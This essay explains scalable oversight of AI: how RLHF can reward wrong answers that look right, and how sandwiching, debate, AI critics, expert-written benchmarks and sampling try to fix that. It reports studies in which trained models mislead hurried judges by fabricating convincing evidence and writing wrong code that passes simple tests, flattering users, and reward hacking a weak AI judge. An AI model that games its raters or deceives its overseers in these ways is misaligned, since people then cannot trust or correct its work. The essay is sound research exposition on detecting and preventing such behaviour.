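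In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies, with about 4,800 participants, that directly tested whether admitting uncertainty makes an expert less credible. Participants received advice about uncertain events. They preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a probability or a range instead of a definite answer. An expert may therefore be able to say "there's a 70% chance" without losing credibility, as long as she doesn't sound unsure of herself.

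Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test how expressing uncertainty about facts in the news, such as unemployment figures, affects trust. Readers trusted a number slightly less when told that it might be higher or lower but not by how much. Giving a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

Confidence can also backfire. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues published in 2007, participants at first found confident witnesses more credible. Once they learned that a witness had been wrong about something, she lost more credibility if she had been sure of it. A witness who had admitted her doubts could then seem more believable than one who hadn't.

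These results suggest that cautious experts lose less by stating their uncertainty than they might fear, especially if they put a number on it. But none of these experiments involved a warning about AI. A margin of error on the unemployment rate is familiar, and the government will publish another figure next month. Someone who says there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is asking people to act on a number they can't check, while other experts say it is close to zero.

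## Supervising AI with people who know less than it does

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and many raters don't know enough to notice subtle errors. When raters miss errors, training can reward wrong answers that look right. The gap between expert and lay judgment is therefore a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is likely to get worse as the systems improve, because fewer people will be able to catch their mistakes. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't reliably judge unaided.

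### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls data collection, reward modeling and policy optimization. First, a chatbot writes two or more answers to the same question and a rater picks the best. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict raters' choices by scoring each answer, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behavior.

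Suppose a chatbot has two ways of answering the woman who takes methotrexate. The complete answer tells her to ring her doctor before taking any trimethoprim. The neat answer leaves the interaction out, and 70 out of 100 lay raters prefer it because it is shorter and calmer. A standard reward model chooses scores to fit this formula:

P(a rater prefers the neat answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(neat score − complete score))

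The neat answer has to score 0.85 more than the complete one to match the raters' 70%. In theory, the last step multiplies the odds of the neat answer by e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time, it will now give the neat answer about 84% of the time when β is 0.5 and about 97% of the time when β is 0.25.

The raters missed the omission, but the damage came from their also finding the worse answer more attractive. If they had only missed the omission, they would have split evenly and training would not have changed the chatbot. Adding a few pharmacists wouldn't fix this if every vote counted equally. Even if 95% of pharmacists preferred the complete answer, they would have to supply about 31% of the ratings for it to win half the votes.

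### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how students had checked code in a pilot study.

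Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
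| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the first row, each question had two possible answers, and the judges ended up right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed the students' own tests.

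All the judges in the experiment were competent at the task and short of time, so the results apply to hurried raters in general. The experiment didn't compare experts with lay people.

### Was the experiment fair?

The main challenge to this result comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who inspected the code and found that it cut each story to a fraction of its length before passing it to the model. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognize it, training can teach the model little except how to sound persuasive.

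Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model with the full stories, using the reward based on Chatbot Arena, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned very little, but accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often don't have all the facts.

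That reply is reasonable about the raters but not about the model. Oversight is hard when the AI has information that the rater lacks, but in the story experiments neither had it. The results still show that people approve more wrong answers after a model has been trained to win approval from an uninformed grader, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive to mislead exists.

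Commercial systems provide other evidence of it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. Ordinary users' reactions may distort training more than the judgments of paid raters who have instructions to follow.

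### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study oversight before AI systems surpass every expert. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than specialists. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without consulting the specialists or their books, and the specialists then score the result. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts represent future supervisors of an AI that knows more than anyone, and the specialists provide the ground truth those supervisors won't have.

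Medical advice was one of her examples. A model is trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of nonsense from the internet. The challenge is for people without medical training to make it give only sound advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable Anthropic model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions on many subjects, and the other answered questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

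| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed somewhat more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. They also learned to ask about each possible answer in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier mistakes wouldn't influence it.

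The numbers come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one member of each five-person group who had done better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could expect. Even with this feedback, they couldn't reliably tell when they had succeeded. On the exam questions where their combined vote indicated 99% confidence, they were right 81% of the time.

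### What if nobody is the expert?

Sandwiching assumes that the specialists are right. If they share a mistake, a method will score higher for leading lay people to that mistake than for leading them to the truth. Sandwiching also assumes that the model's faults resemble those of future systems. The model Bowman and colleagues used made errors, but its developers had trained it to be helpful, and it had no goal of its own that would give it a reason to deceive people.

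The most important assumption is that help that raises lay people to the level of experts would also raise experts above their own level. There is a decent argument for this. The non-experts work without consulting specialists, so the method doesn't need specialists to run. If it worked on the first attempt in medicine, law and physics, and kept working as models improved, it would be odd for it to fail exactly where human knowledge ends.

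But today's models learned medicine largely from books and articles by doctors, many of whom were explaining it to people who didn't know it. When a model helps a lay person, it may partly be passing on a doctor's explanation. No such explanations exist for ideas that no human has had. A system might find a treatment that works for reasons no biologist understands, and it would have to explain those reasons without human examples to learn from.

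Researchers also use the experts to decide which methods to keep. If they try 20 methods and choose the one that brings lay people closest to the experts' answers, that method may have done best partly by luck or because it suited those particular questions. They can check this on new questions, but only while experts can still answer them.

A failure in sandwiching is more informative than a success. If a method can't help a lay person judge medical advice that doctors can judge easily, there is little reason to rely on it for problems doctors can't solve. A success would be stronger evidence if the method worked equally well at several levels, such as helping schoolchildren judge undergraduate work and undergraduates judge research. Researchers could also test methods on questions that no specialist can answer today but that events or a formal proof will settle later.

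### Two AI systems and a judge

One method researchers have tested this way is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of an AI defend different answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In the methotrexate example, one copy would point out that the neat answer ignores an interaction between the two drugs. The woman's son could then look up the interaction, which he would otherwise have had no reason to suspect.

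Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading short arguments for both sides didn't help people answer questions about stories they had little time to read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges but let the AI debaters quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

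Those judges needed information from a document, and the debaters could show them pieces of it. A lay person reading a research proof has the whole document but still can't judge it. Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind used AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate consistently beat letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

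Later experiments used real claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged statements about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who talked to one AI adviser, which argued for a right or wrong answer as instructed, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

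The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because people who ignored their first opinion and guessed at random between the two answers would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. After the debate, more than four in ten people were still wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

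*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surface features of an argument can win a debate. The 369 participants read debates about detective stories and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a significant effect.

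Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric might matter less. But speaking order also strongly influenced their judges, though nobody had designed it to persuade them. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

### AI critics

A simpler aid is a critique, in which one AI lists the faults in another's work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who read AI-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to review code. The model caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented problems. People working with it invented fewer than it did alone. False criticisms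 are a particular danger for lay judges, who may be unable to tell them from real ones.

Critics can also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking, and Wen and colleagues looked for it with human judges.

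The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is valuable because someone training a model on work that nobody can check wouldn't know when to stop.

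The critic's output also had to be limited. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a 150-word limit, but this kept the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment shows that a critic can make a weak judge harder to exploit, but not that this would work with a lay person as the judge.

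There have also been null results. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing it further added little. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the debaters are already better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superhuman system should meet that condition, but people would struggle to confirm this in a field where they can't grade the answers.

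### Tests that experts write and grade

AI developers don't have to rely on lay judges yet, because most tasks still have human experts. Some of the best-known benchmarks use experts in different ways.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, selected because specialists could answer them and others couldn't. People with or working towards doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% on the questions collected. Skilled people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

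Rein and colleagues intended GPQA for research on oversight, since a lay judge can't just look up the answers. But OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had outscored specialists on the hardest part of the set. Sandwiching requires a model that is more capable than the lay judges but less capable than the specialists, so a model that outscores the specialists no longer qualifies.

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote the marking scheme for 5,000 conversations about health. They set out what a good answer should include or avoid and how many points each item was worth. An AI model then applies their criteria, so OpenAI can test a new chatbot without asking physicians to grade its answers. This saves a lot of time, but the grading can miss a dangerous statement that no physician anticipated.

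OpenAI also showed physicians AI answers and asked them to write better ones. The physicians' versions scored higher on HealthBench's criteria than the original answers when those came from models released by September 2024, but not when they came from April 2025 models. The physicians may have had little to add, or the criteria may not have captured what they added.

In GDPval, also from OpenAI in 2025, professionals judge finished work. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, along with their own solutions. Other members of the same occupation then compared those solutions with an AI's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the tasks. OpenAI observed that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout,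 and GPT-5 on accuracy. Layout matters in real slides, but the result suggests that appearance can influence professionals' judgments too.

Visitors to public rankings such as Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like and vote for the answer they prefer. Wen and colleagues describe these visitors as often untrained and anonymous, and say they spend as little as a minute on the task. Users may be the best judges of whether a birthday poem suits a relative. Their votes are good evidence of which model people enjoy using, but weak evidence that a model gives correct answers about drug interactions.

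Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned to be chatty in the Arena, where it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked about 32nd. The two versions might have differed much less on a test with an answer key.

### Teachers checking an AI's marks

Expert oversight also has limits when experts can see the AI's verdict. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been altered by at least two points on a five-point scale.

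The teachers disagreed 44% of the time with the 26 altered scores that the researchers judged to be valid tests. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger alterations more often, rising from 29% for a two-point gap to 55% for a four-point gap. The researchers planted the errors in the AI's scores, not in the videos, so the study measured how well experts check an AI assessor.

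The teachers seldom changed their own ratings: 17% of the time when the AI's score was correct and 21% of the time when the researchers had altered it. Keeping one's own rating is sensible when the AI is wrong, but an AI assistant won't help experts much if they hardly distinguish good advice from bad when they revise. The teachers' ratings did move closer to the reference scores, although a researcher had set those scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller when Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the teachers' earlier ratings.

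One video about cell division wrongly said that DNA replication happens during prophase I, when it happens earlier. All 12 teachers initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the mistake. One teacher admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. They were all experts in teaching, but most were probably lay assessors on this question.

### Where to spend an expert's hour

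Wen and colleagues say that training would ideally use judgments from experts with no time limit, but that these cost too much to collect on a large scale. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training chatbots with human feedback used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and a team of about 40 contractors. If each prompt took an hour, one expert working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 18 years. A large company could hire 200 doctors and finish in about five weeks, but it couldn't hire that many experts in a branch of mathematics with only 30 specialists.

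Developers therefore have to choose which work experts see. Sending experts the answers that lay raters disagree about would settle many doubtful cases, but it would miss the failures that lay raters don't notice, because the raters would agree about those answers. For example, they might all approve an answer that leaves out a drug interaction.

A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose pharmacists check 200 randomly chosen answers that lay raters approved and find serious errors in 20. The developer then knows that about 10% of the approved answers have serious errors, give or take four percentage points, and has 20 examples of what the raters overlook. If the errors share a cause, such as missing interactions, the pharmacists can write a rule that lay raters or an AI critic can apply to the remaining answers. The sample won't reveal errors that the pharmacists also miss.
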